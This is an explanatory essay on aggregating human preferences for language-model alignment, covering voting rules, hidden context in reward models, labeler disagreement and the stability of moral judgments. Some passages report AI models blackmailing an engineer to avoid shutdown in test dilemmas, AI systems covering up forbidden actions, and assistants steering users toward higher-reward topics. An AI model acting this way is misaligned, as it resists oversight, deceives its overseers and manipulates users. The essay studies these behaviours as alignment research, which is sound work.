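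Coyne advises running a separate labeling exercise for each quality. The company can set the assistant's tone, people with medical knowledge can check a dosage, and a sample of the community can say what is offensive. The public should decide whether the assistant says who won the 2020 United States election or declines to answer, although the result is a matter of fact. This would cost more than a single exercise, and someone would still have to weigh the results when qualities such as tone and accuracy conflict. Coyne concedes that setting those weights raises the choice between extension, evidence and authority again.

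### Choosing the voting rule openly

A developer who accepts that people really disagree still needs a rule for turning their preferences into the behaviour of one model. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should choose this rule deliberately. They expect the results to be fairer, more accurate on questions of fact, and easier for the public to accept. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, offers many such rules, and different rules can lead to very different behaviour from the same preferences.

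In one of their examples, 23 people rank three options, which we can take to be three answers to the same request:

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant run-off removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, uses head-to-head contests. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the results form a cycle. The rule discards the narrowest result, A over B, and B wins. Three respectable rules therefore produce three different winners from the same ballots. Under idealised conditions, fitting a reward model ranks answers as the Borda count does, so developers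 who use RLHF have already chosen a rule, perhaps without knowing it.

No rule for combining people's preferences is perfect. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that take any set of individual rankings of three or more options and return one complete and consistent ranking. He required that if everyone prefers one option to another, the result must rank it higher, and that the order of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that the only rules meeting all these requirements copy the ranking of one particular person. A developer therefore has to decide which requirement to relax.

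Conitzer and colleagues single out some properties that matter especially when a rule combines people's preferences for AI. One is that listing near-copies of an option should not make it lose, since language models produce near-copies of the same answer all the time. Suppose 52 per cent of a group would rather eat at a Chinese restaurant than an Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options and its supporters divide evenly between them, the Indian restaurant wins with 48 per cent of first choices. The rule should also resist misreporting. If two labelers rate an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3, the third can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. The median stays at 6 either way.

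Conitzer and colleagues suggest putting an explicit rule into training by having a jury rank each set of answers and combining the rankings before fitting the reward model. Developers could instead model how different kinds of people would rate an answer and simulate a vote among a representative population. A system could also use ethical principles in place of human voters, rating each answer by several principles and combining the ratings.

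Later research has found faults in existing methods and proposed repairs. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every labeler agrees on them. The model scores all answers with the same parameters, so it may get a unanimous pair wrong to fit many other comparisons better. The original proof covers simple reward models, and later work extends it to richer ones. One repair for near-copies gives less weight to answers that have many others close to them. It works, but the developer must first define when two answers are close.

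Researchers have responded to circular majorities with maximal lotteries, which are random mixes of answers that no other mix beats on average in majority comparisons. For the 23 voters above, the lottery would give A three times in eleven, B seven times and C once. A method called Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards such a mix by having it compete against versions of itself. Maximal lotteries do little for an ordinary minority, since if 70 per cent of people prefer coffee to tea, the lottery always gives coffee.

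Halpern and colleagues also show that it matters how many comparisons each labeler makes. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everybody, while another is worth 3 to half the public and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a developer who cares about broad approval would choose the first. One comparison from each labeler cannot show which answer has that approval, for the same reason that it could not separate mild coffee drinkers from committed ones. Two comparisons from each person can, given some assumptions about how preferences are structured. This supports the view that the fault lies in how preferences are collected, since a second comparison from each person recovers information that single comparisons would miss, however many people were asked. But these results are proofs about idealised labelers, and it is uncertain how much they would change a commercial assistant. Coyne also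 points out that no voting rule can repair the labels if the developer has already dismissed the dissenters or asked an ambiguous question.

### Writing the principles down

Companies have meanwhile begun to state more of the standard their models should meet. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its general-access Claude models, and Anthropic calls it "the final authority on our vision for Claude". According to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026), the company uses it to produce training examples and rank answers. The constitution relies mostly on principles the model has to reason from, but it also includes a few absolute bans, such as one on helping to make biological weapons.

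OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In a comment that appears in thezvi's newsletter post *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that the two documents may differ on key points but that both companies see a growing need for stated targets and transparency. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge how its models should answer contested requests. It compared their judgments with the Model Spec and revised parts of the text where the two differed.

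These documents state a standard openly, but they keep much of the preference-based method, since a model that applies them can still rank one answer above another. In Coyne's terms, a company that writes the principles extends its own judgment, and the model that applies them supplies evidence, drawn from its training text, about what the words mean. A representative public body that wrote the principles would bring in authority. In OpenAI's exercise, the public's judgments served as evidence rather than authority, because the company decided which disagreements to act on.

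A written principle can also come with a reason. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested whether reasons improve a model's behaviour. It used fictional dilemmas in which a model acting on its own could reach its goal by misbehaving, for example by blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant had behaved well reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. Choosing the transcripts by their score from the RLHF preference model worked even less well. But when the assistant in the transcripts also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

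They got an even better result by training on conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens (fragments of words) of these conversations brought the rate to about 1 per cent, while it took about 85 million tokens of transcripts resembling the test to do the same. Training on the advice also improved the model's behaviour on a separate, broader audit. The last step in preparing the data was to have Claude rewrite each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

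These results give some support to critics of preferences. The model learned much less from copying the right choice alone than from copying the choice with its reasons. The preference model's failure also fits the criticism that preferences miss context. Anthropic had done most of its earlier safety training on ordinary chat, and Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model was poorly calibrated for a setting in which the AI acts on its own. But a preference model with suitable training might have done better, and the study didn't compare Claude's written reasons with reasons from human labelers. It also measured how well a model absorbs a standard that Anthropic had already chosen, so it doesn't address whose standard to use.

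How far such training carries over is uncertain. Anthropic has reported that teaching models the content of their specification improves how they generalise from later alignment training. Yet in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The same post mentions AI systems, including Claude, that attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey was commenting on alignment training in general, not repeating the experiment. Kutasov and colleagues had themselves found that training on dilemmas similar to the test barely helped elsewhere. They worked mostly with older and smaller models and warned that their methods might weaken as models improve. Learning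 the reasons behind a behaviour seems to help a model extend what it has learned, but a model that can explain a principle may not always act on it.

### A floor that preferences cannot lower

Better questions and better voting rules won't help if the preferences themselves are bad. Kazeev and Phan support this point with surveys. In one, 68 per cent of Europeans agreed that bribery or connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. In another, about 30 per cent of adults worldwide said raising a child properly requires physical punishment. People also say they want accuracy but rate an answer more highly if it agrees with them, so they reward answers they would not endorse on reflection.

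Kazeev and Phan therefore allow pluralism only where a model meets their minimum standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. A model should adapt freely to local conventions such as language and formality. It should also adapt to real disagreements about values, such as economic growth versus conservation, where no outside test makes one side correct. It should not adapt to a preference for being deceived or for bending the law. Developers should not pursue competence at the expense of honesty, because an AI judged only by results would learn to tell useful lies. It might exaggerate a treatment's chance of success so that a patient keeps taking it.

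Coyne would have the public decide whether an assistant should say who won an election. But Kazeev and Phan would presumably want the assistant to give the result whatever the public preferred, because they treat refusal as a fallback for when no acceptable answer exists.

Someone still has to choose the floor, and critics can object that this one reflects a Western tradition. Kazeev and Phan admit that any defence of it comes from within some tradition, but reply that each standard can be tested against something other than popularity: reality for accuracy, outcomes for competence, the model's own estimate of what is true for honesty, and predictable enforcement for lawfulness. This reply works well for accuracy but less well for the cases that worry them most. Physical punishment at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, and a model can describe its effects accurately and honestly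 while helping a parent who wants obedience above all. To rule this out, the developer has to judge that the child's welfare matters more than the parent's goal, which none of the four tests establishes. Kazeev and Phan would publish the floor and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it, so human judgments would serve as evidence about the floor itself.

These camps disagree partly about facts. Experiments could test whether recording labelers' reasons and circumstances lets developers predict judgments in new cases, and whether a model that has learned a principle applies it in unfamiliar situations more reliably than one trained on better comparisons. Even if everyone agreed on the results, people would still dispute whether a company may align a widely used assistant to its own judgment, what it owes to those whose view loses a fair vote, when a majority is wrong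 enough for developers to overrule it, and who has the standing to decide that.

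## Whether a judgment made in one context can guide another

When a reward model applies labelers' judgments to new requests, the record of those judgments is usually incomplete. It may omit what the answer was for and who was asking, and it may also omit which labeler made the choice and what that person's background was. A developer can fix one of these omissions without fixing the other. If labelers are told about the user's circumstances, the developer still won't know whether a conservative and a liberal would choose differently. Recording every labeler's politics could help answer that question, but the developer would still need to find out what the user wanted the answer for.

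### A good answer and what is good for a person

OpenAI asked labelers how well a reply followed the user's instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this question is about whether the reply is good of its kind, which is different from whether it is good for the user overall. Similarly, a knife can be well made but unsuitable as a present for a three-year-old.

Suppose someone asks for a plan to lose ten kilos by the summer. Labelers compare a strict calorie-counting plan with vague encouragement and choose the plan, which is clearly the better answer to that request. But if the user is recovering from an eating disorder, the encouragement would be better for them. The labelers made no mistake, and hiring more of them wouldn't help. How good a reply is for a person depends on facts about that person, which the labelers didn't use when they ranked the replies.

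Some judgments carry over from one context to another. The economist Amartya Sen called a value judgment "basic" if it is supposed to apply in all conceivable circumstances. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that many comparisons between answers, perhaps most, are non-basic. A doctor may need a different reply to a medical question than a patient would, and good advice on etiquette varies from country to country. A preference for a correct sum over a wrong one is much closer to basic, because it is hard to think of a context that would reverse it.

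### How hidden context enters the score

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean any information that affects a labeler's judgment but never reaches the reward model, including the situation, who the labeler is, and lapses of attention. The reward model must give each answer a single score, so training has to combine judgments that people made for different reasons. The paper proves that training combines them by the Borda count. To find an answer's Borda count in this setting, take the share of people who prefer it to another answer, and add up those shares over all the other answers.

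Suppose 60 per cent of labelers rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B wins, although 60 per cent of labelers prefer A to it. If the developer removes C, A beats B by 60 to 40.

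This happens because training fits the Bradley–Terry formula so that, at the best fit, each answer's predicted total of wins equals the total labelers gave it. A higher score means more predicted wins against every rival, so the order of the scores must match the order of the totals. Here the fitted scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The reward model therefore predicts that 42 per cent of people would choose A over B, but 60 per cent did. Unlimited data from the same labelers wouldn't correct this, because the formula cannot represent two groups with different rankings.

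B is nobody's last choice, and some people would call it the fairer winner. But developers should worry that the result depends on C, an answer that every labeler ranks below B. The developer decides which version of the model supplies the answers and how many to draw, and can therefore change the winner without changing any labeler's opinion, usually by accident.

The theorem also assumes that the developer draws pairs uniformly at random. If labelers saw A against B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, A would get the highest score. A's supporters can also make A win by falsely ranking B last, which changes the totals to 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B.

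Combining judgments in this way is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if hidden context only adds random noise, independently and in the same way for every answer, the reward model will normally rank answers by their average value to people. Labelers' tiredness or distraction might add this kind of noise. Problems arise when the hidden context favours particular answers.

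Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Say 80 per cent of customers are well off and find the information a small nuisance, a loss of 1, while for the other 20 per cent it is worth 10. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2, so including the information does more good than harm. But 80 per cent of the comparisons go against it, and the chatbot learns to leave it out. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't record how much the choice matters to the person making it. They add that giving weight to strong preferences is also risky, since the people with the most extreme preferences may want something harmful.

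Researchers tested the effect of missing context on a public dataset from Anthropic. Labelers had judged half of the pairs of answers by which was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful, but a reward model trained on all of the data isn't told which question the labelers were answering. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of replies to "jailbreaks", prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful reply higher 4 per cent of the time, but it was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers to ordinary requests. A model trained on both halves scored the harmful reply higher 25 per cent of the time.

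Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained a reward model to produce a range of possible scores for each answer, which widens where labelers' judgments conflict. When they ranked answers by the bottom of the range, the harmful reply ranked higher only 13 per cent of the time, and accuracy on helpfulness fell by just two points. This method can detect that something is missing even if nobody recorded it, but it can't identify what is missing. The researchers tested only the scoring of existing replies and didn't train a chatbot on the scores.

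### How often raters disagree

Pitis and colleagues cite earlier studies in which two annotators picked the same answer only about 65 per cent of the time, below the 73 per cent that OpenAI reported for its labelers. Annotators choosing at random would agree 50 per cent of the time. Agreement would be about 65 per cent if, in every pair of answers, about 77 per cent of people preferred one answer and 23 per cent preferred the other.

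*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure: raters differed in 85 per cent of cases. About three people rated each reply on its own, using a five-point scale for qualities such as toxicity and helpfulness. The figure is high partly because even a one-point gap counts as a difference, and three people choosing at random would differ 96 per cent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha is a better measure. It is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. For toxicity, it was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each demographic group that the researchers checked. People of the same sex, ethnicity or political leaning clearly agreed more than chance would predict, but they still often disagreed.

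Reward models also fail to reproduce many of the labels they learn from. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a small open-source reward model trained on the same Anthropic dataset and found that it scored the answer the labeler had rejected higher in 26 per cent of pairs. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers, it agreed with the labelers on 86 per cent of the pairs where the reward model matched them both before and after training on this data, but on only 34 per cent of the pairs where the reward model differed from them both times. The two separately trained models therefore tended to disagree with the labelers on the same pairs. Revel and colleagues attribute this partly to ambiguous entries. The dataset's mixture of two labeling questions may also have contributed.

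Two labelers may disagree because they imagine different users, hold different values, or make a mistake, and a labeler who makes a mistake may choose differently the next day. The disagreement alone doesn't show why they disagreed, so separating these causes requires experiments that supply the missing information and measure how the labelers' choices change.

### Supplying the missing situation

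Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 examples in which the better answer depends entirely on the context. In one, a user asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One reply stresses nutrition and history, which suits a student in a nutrition class. The other stresses profits and supply chains, which suits a student preparing for a business competition.

Without the context, every model the researchers tested was right about half the time, as the design guarantees. With a sentence saying which qualities mattered, GPT-4 Turbo was right 90 per cent of the time. It was right only 75 per cent of the time when the context described the user's situation and it had to work out what that implied. A much smaller model trained on similar examples reached 96 per cent on the same descriptions, so much of the weakness came from a lack of suitable training. People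 who checked a hundred examples of each type agreed with the intended answer at least 95 per cent of the time.

The models could also ignore context. When Pitis and colleagues told them to give bad answers higher ratings, one version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, still rated the ordinarily preferred answer higher in 86 per cent of pairs from one dataset. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may well follow such instructions better.

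The examples show that context can decide which answer is better, but not how often, because the researchers chose cases where it would. The effect was weaker in real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. For 1,000 of the visitors' choices, the researchers had GPT-4 generate a likely context from the request and the two answers. Adding this context raised GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the human choices from 72 to 77 per cent, and most of the other models gained less. The generated context may not match the visitor's real one, so the true effect could be larger.

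In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and personal finance, including managing debt and buying a home. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as heavy debt, chronic illness and isolation. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once with one.

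When the judge had no profile, the answers scored about 5, or safe. For highly vulnerable clients, the same answers scored about 3, or somewhat unsafe. For clients with low vulnerability, the scores stayed the same or rose slightly, so the judge didn't mark answers down just because it had a profile.

The chatbots in this first experiment had no information about the clients they were advising. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to the question. With five facts, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose to almost 4, still about a point below the score the judge gave without a profile. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and the ones that users said they would be most likely to mention, and the two lists largely overlapped.

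The researchers didn't check o3's ratings against those of human experts, and they advise readers to trust the direction of the effect more than its size. Even so, the result applies to labeling, because a labeler who sees only a question and an answer is in the same position as the judge without a profile. The labeler will tend to rate the answer for an average user, and that rating will be least accurate for the people whom a bad answer could hurt most.

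### Who did the judging

Ali and colleagues studied the other omission. Their 1,095 participants, from the United States and Germany, each rated five replies to gender-related prompts. The replies came from a model without safety training, so that some would be offensive. Male participants rated them 18 per cent less toxic than female participants did. Conservatives rated them 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a type of regression that usually measures the odds of giving a higher rating, so they shouldn't be read as differences on the five-point scale.

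The researchers then used DPO to train seven open models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings produced text that was about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberal rather than conservative participants' ratings, or on White rather than Black participants' ratings, scored almost 5 points higher on emotional awareness. A language model scored the text and agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time.

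Models trained on ratings from the groups who saw more emotional awareness in the replies showed less of it themselves. A plausible explanation is that generous raters accept mediocre replies, so a model learns less from their ratings about what a good reply looks like. A model trained on a group's ratings doesn't necessarily behave in the way that group would rate most highly.

The labelers' background therefore does reach the finished model, but in this study the way the researchers handled disagreement mattered more. They measured how much training reduced toxicity compared with the untrained model:

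| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Use the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Use one rater at random | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information and that discarding it weakens training. The amount of data could explain part of the pattern, since raters seldom agreed unanimously and keeping only unanimous cases leaves little to train on. But it can't easily explain why averaging did better than majority voting, since both leave one rating for each reply. An average of 2, 3 and 5 still reflects the rater who gave the 5. However, the outcome was lower toxicity on a single scale, which is different from treating every group's view fairly. The low agreement within demographic groups also limits what a developer could learn from knowing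 a labeler's group.

### A survey that leaves out an option

Surveys on machine ethics can also omit context through the choices they offer. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car should spare. In each scenario, participants had to choose between two groups of possible victims. They favoured the young over the old and, more weakly, women over men and high-status people over low-status ones.

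In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Bigman and Gray argued that this format had produced some of the apparent preferences. They surveyed about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain. Half had to choose whom the car should kill, and 87.7 per cent of them saved women over men. The others could also choose to "treat the lives of men and women equally", and 97.9 per cent did. In a further survey, 89.9 per cent preferred a car that considered factors such as the number of victims over one that also considered age, gender and status.

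The Moral Machine team responded in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). They pointed out that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not, which made equal treatment sound painless. One could just as accurately describe equal treatment as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had tried a version that mentioned killing in all three options. Equal treatment remained very popular (92.6 per cent chose it for gender), but its share fell by 16 to 27 points for half of the questions.

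The team also argued that the original format didn't force anyone to discriminate by age. Each scenario varied at least two features at once, so participants who thought age irrelevant could choose based on the other features. If millions had done so, age would have had no weight in the results.

They also had unpublished data from sliders that users could set after finishing the scenarios. Each feature had a slider with equal treatment at the midpoint, and 585,531 people moved at least one. Most preferences that were strong in the scenarios, including the one for saving the young, stayed strong. Equal treatment was the most common setting for gender and fitness, where the original preferences had been weak. Only social status showed a clear conflict, since people had favoured saving high-status people in the scenarios but set the slider to equal treatment. Each slider started at an estimate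 of the user's own preference, which may have influenced the final setting, and the users were volunteers.

The two sides agree more than their exchange suggests, since with both methods people most often choose equality on gender, fitness and status when they can. The results still conflict on age, where about 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted equal treatment and the slider users favoured the young. This matters for any system that turns such data into rules, as Noothigattu and colleagues did with Moral Machine comparisons. A forced choice between two victims measures which features influence people when one victim must be chosen, but a developer can't assume that people want a car to act on those features. As with answer C, the result depends partly on which options the designer offers.

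### Making context an input

The obvious fix is to give the reward model the missing context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write this reward as R(s, c), where s is the current state, including the assistant's answer, and c is the context. The same pineapple essay can then score highly in the nutrition class and poorly in the business competition. The context could be an instruction from the company that deploys the model, a description of the user, or a mode that the user selects.

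Pitis and colleagues show how this divides the problem. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two answers, and let hats mark the reward model's estimates. If the true context is c and the system assumes that it is ĉ, then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The left side is the total error. The first term on the right is the error the model would make if it had the right context, and the second is the effect of assuming the wrong one. Suppose the nutrition essay is really better by 2 points for our student. Given the right context, the model would estimate 1.5, but it assumes the context is the business competition and estimates −1.5. The first term is 0.5 and the second is 3, for a total error of 3.5. A developer in this position should spend money on finding out what users want the essay for, since collecting more comparisons of essays would do little good.

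With the context recorded, developers can also choose how to combine people's preferences instead of being tied to the Borda count. The college chatbot could mention the Pell Grant to low-income students and leave it out for others. If the chatbot didn't know a student's income, the company could still weigh the likely benefits and drawbacks of mentioning the grant.

A system might learn the context from a person's earlier choices. Pitis and colleagues wrote five imaginary user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers as each user would. Their reward model predicted 53 per cent of these choices without a profile and 80 per cent with the true one. When GPT-4 Turbo inferred the profile from examples of the user's choices, the figure was 64 per cent with two examples and 76 per cent with 32. This is encouraging because it requires little data from each person. But the simulated users had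 consistent tastes, and real people may answer differently when asked again.

### The incentive to steer users

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a context-sensitive reward creates a new problem if the system adds up its reward over time:

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

An assistant might score 0.4 for each turn spent tutoring a student in chemistry and 0.9 for each turn spent telling jokes. Ten turns of tutoring would total 4. If the assistant spent two turns on chemistry and persuaded the student to ask for jokes in the other eight, the total would be 8. Training for the highest total would therefore reward the assistant for changing the subject, even though R gives sensible scores within each context.

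The comparisons don't prevent this. Labelers compare one chemistry explanation with another, or one joke with another, so their choices determine only the differences between scores within a context. The relative value of the two contexts is then an accident of training. Adding 100 to every joke's score would leave all the predicted choices the same but make jokes worth almost any amount of persuasion.

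The problem arises only if training rewards whole conversations and the system can influence what comes next. Basic RLHF scores each answer separately, so making the next request easier does not increase the model's reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that context-sensitive rewards may be adequate for systems this limited in scope. They are concerned about assistants that plan over long periods.

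For those, they propose a system that has no preference between conversations with different sequences of contexts. It would prefer good tutoring to bad, but would have no preference between eight turns of jokes and eight more of chemistry, so it would have no reason to bring about either. They admit it is unclear how to build this at scale. A reinforcement-learning scheme exists for the related problem of making a system indifferent to whether people shut it down, but it may not extend to changes of context. They also mention balancing the rewards of different contexts, which would at least address the arbitrary gap between chemistry and jokes.

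### Whether the data needed grows too fast

Another objection is that there are too many contexts to learn. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, describe a "trilemma", in which no RLHF system can be representative of diverse people, robust to attacks and changed conditions, and affordable to train. They say that achieving the first two takes a number of operations of at least the order of

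κ · 2^d / (ε² n δ)

Here d is the number of dimensions of context, ε is the permitted error in representing people's values, δ is the permitted chance of failure under changed conditions, and n is the size of the population. For a global population, ε is set below 0.01 and δ below 0.001. If each dimension is a yes-or-no fact, 50 dimensions give 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion, and each further dimension doubles the number.

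The paper announces a proof but only sketches the argument, and it never defines κ. The formula also has n in the denominator, so serving a thousand times as many people would make the minimum a thousand times smaller, which is the opposite of what the paper argues about scale.

The definition of representativeness is much weaker than its name suggests. It requires only that the system's estimate of a model's average value to people be within ε of the true average. If value is scored from 0 to 1, a random sample of fewer than 20,000 people is enough to put the estimate for a given model within 0.01 of the true average with 95 per cent confidence, however large the population is. A model could also meet this definition while serving a minority very badly, as long as the system estimated the average correctly.

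The factor 2^d depends on the further assumption that preferences in one combination of facts can't help predict preferences in another. If each of the 50 facts simply raised or lowered an answer's score by a fixed amount, a developer would need to estimate only about 50 numbers. Real preferences are more complicated, since debt and illness together may change what is safe in ways that neither does alone. But they are surely not arbitrary, and a reward model trained on some contexts can often predict preferences in others reasonably well. Sahoo and colleagues concede that their worst-case reasoning may be too pessimistic for particular settings. They suggest, among other things, concentrating on a core of about 30 values, testing only against realistic threats, and asking people for judgments mainly where the model is uncertain.

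The bound therefore gives no good reason to think that context-sensitive rewards are impossible. Developers still can't collect judgments for every combination of circumstances, so they have to extrapolate. The extrapolation will be least reliable for people whose circumstances are unusual, such as Kempermann and colleagues' highly vulnerable clients, who have several problems at once.

### What long conversations and memory change

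Assistants can now read long conversations, and major providers let them remember facts from earlier ones. This weakens the complaint that assistants don't know the user's situation, because a user who mentioned an eating disorder in March doesn't have to repeat it when asking for a diet in May. Over several months, a regular user might reveal far more than the five facts in Kempermann and colleagues' second experiment. But that experiment used single questions and did not test memory, so it is uncertain how much memory would reduce the remaining gap.

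A model that has a fact available may also fail to use it well. It learns how much weight to give a user's debts or illnesses partly from its training. Labelers who rated answers without those facts can't have taught it this, although it may have learned something similar from general text or written principles. A better test of memory would show raters the same history that the model receives and check whether they then prefer different answers. That requires access to real conversations, which are often private. Kempermann and colleagues suggest that users could donate them, but doubt that donors would be representative.

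Memory does not solve the problem of unknown judges, because an assistant may know a great deal about its user and still apply a standard it learned from labelers whose identities nobody recorded. Memory also increases the risk of steering, since an assistant that talks to someone for months has many more chances to influence what they ask for.

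## Whether people give the same answer when asked again

Developers usually have only one answer from each labeler to each question, even when they know who the labeler was and what that person had in mind. Training a system on that answer assumes that the labeler would say the same a week later. Researchers can check this by repeating questions in later sessions, and the most thorough checks so far concern kidney allocation.

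### The same patients again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. They ran two studies, each with up to ten sessions over two weeks and 60 pairs of patients per session. Six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. To make these pairs harder to recognise, they varied which patient was on the left and the order of the facts about each patient. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but analysed only the 19 and 52 who answered at least half of the 600 questions.

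The researchers meant three of the six pairs to be easy and three to be hard. In one hard pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years for a kidney and supported an elderly relative. Patient B would gain 20 years, had waited three years and supported nobody. The two also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. Participants chose A 53 per cent of the time.

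A person's stability on a pair is the percentage of times they gave their more frequent answer. Someone who chose A eight times out of ten is 80 per cent stable, and the lowest possible figure is 50 per cent. In the second study, average stability was about 99 per cent on the easy pairs and 86 to 88 per cent on the hard ones. Only five of the 52 people were fully stable on all six pairs. In the first study, stability on the supposedly hard pairs was 90 to 95 per cent, but people mostly agreed on two of those three pairs.

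Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. In the second study, participants saw a prompt to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. On the hard pairs, they took longer when they departed from their usual answer. The closeness of the choice mattered most. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers, and people wavered more on hard pairs when their own model gave the two patients similar scores.

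Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar design with far more people. They described each patient by eight facts and held up to five sessions, about two days apart. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. These 404 departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient.

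People also change their answers in cases that don't involve kidney patients. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked people three times, about a week apart, to judge dilemmas in which sacrificing some people would save others. According to Boerstler and colleagues, between 8 and 20 per cent of participants switched between saying that someone should and should not make the sacrifice. A blog summary of the work, *how stable are moral judgments* (2022), reports that answers to other moral questionnaires were about as unstable, so the switching does not seem to be due to such dilemmas being unusually confusing.

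### What wavering does to a label

Suppose a labeler departs from their usual answer 14 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion. Two sittings agree if the labeler gives the usual answer both times or departs from it both times:

0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14 ≈ 0.76

A developer who asked twice would therefore get two different answers about a quarter of the time. In a real group, the two answers would match a little more often, perhaps 80 per cent of the time, because some people never waver and others answer almost at random. Wavering also limits how accurately any reward model can predict labels. A model that always predicted this labeler's usual answer would still be wrong on 14 per cent of new labels.

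When each label comes from a different person, inconsistent answers can look like disagreement between people. If 100 people all usually choose patient A, but each chooses patient B 14 per cent of the time, the vote will be about 86 to 14. The vote would be the same if 86 people always chose A and 14 always chose B. Asking the people who chose B a second time would distinguish the two cases, because most of those who usually choose A would now do so.

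Inconsistent answers can also make a real minority look larger than it is. If 70 per cent of people usually choose A and 30 per cent usually choose B, and everyone departs from their usual choice 14 per cent of the time, A gets 0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.14, or about 64 per cent of the vote. A still wins, but the minority appears to be about 36 per cent instead of 30.

### Whether the rule behind the answers changes

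People might waver on individual pairs while applying the same general rule throughout. To test this, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's 60 answers from each session. They then had the models from two sessions predict the person's choices on 10,000 random pairs of patients, and measured how far the predictions agreed:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

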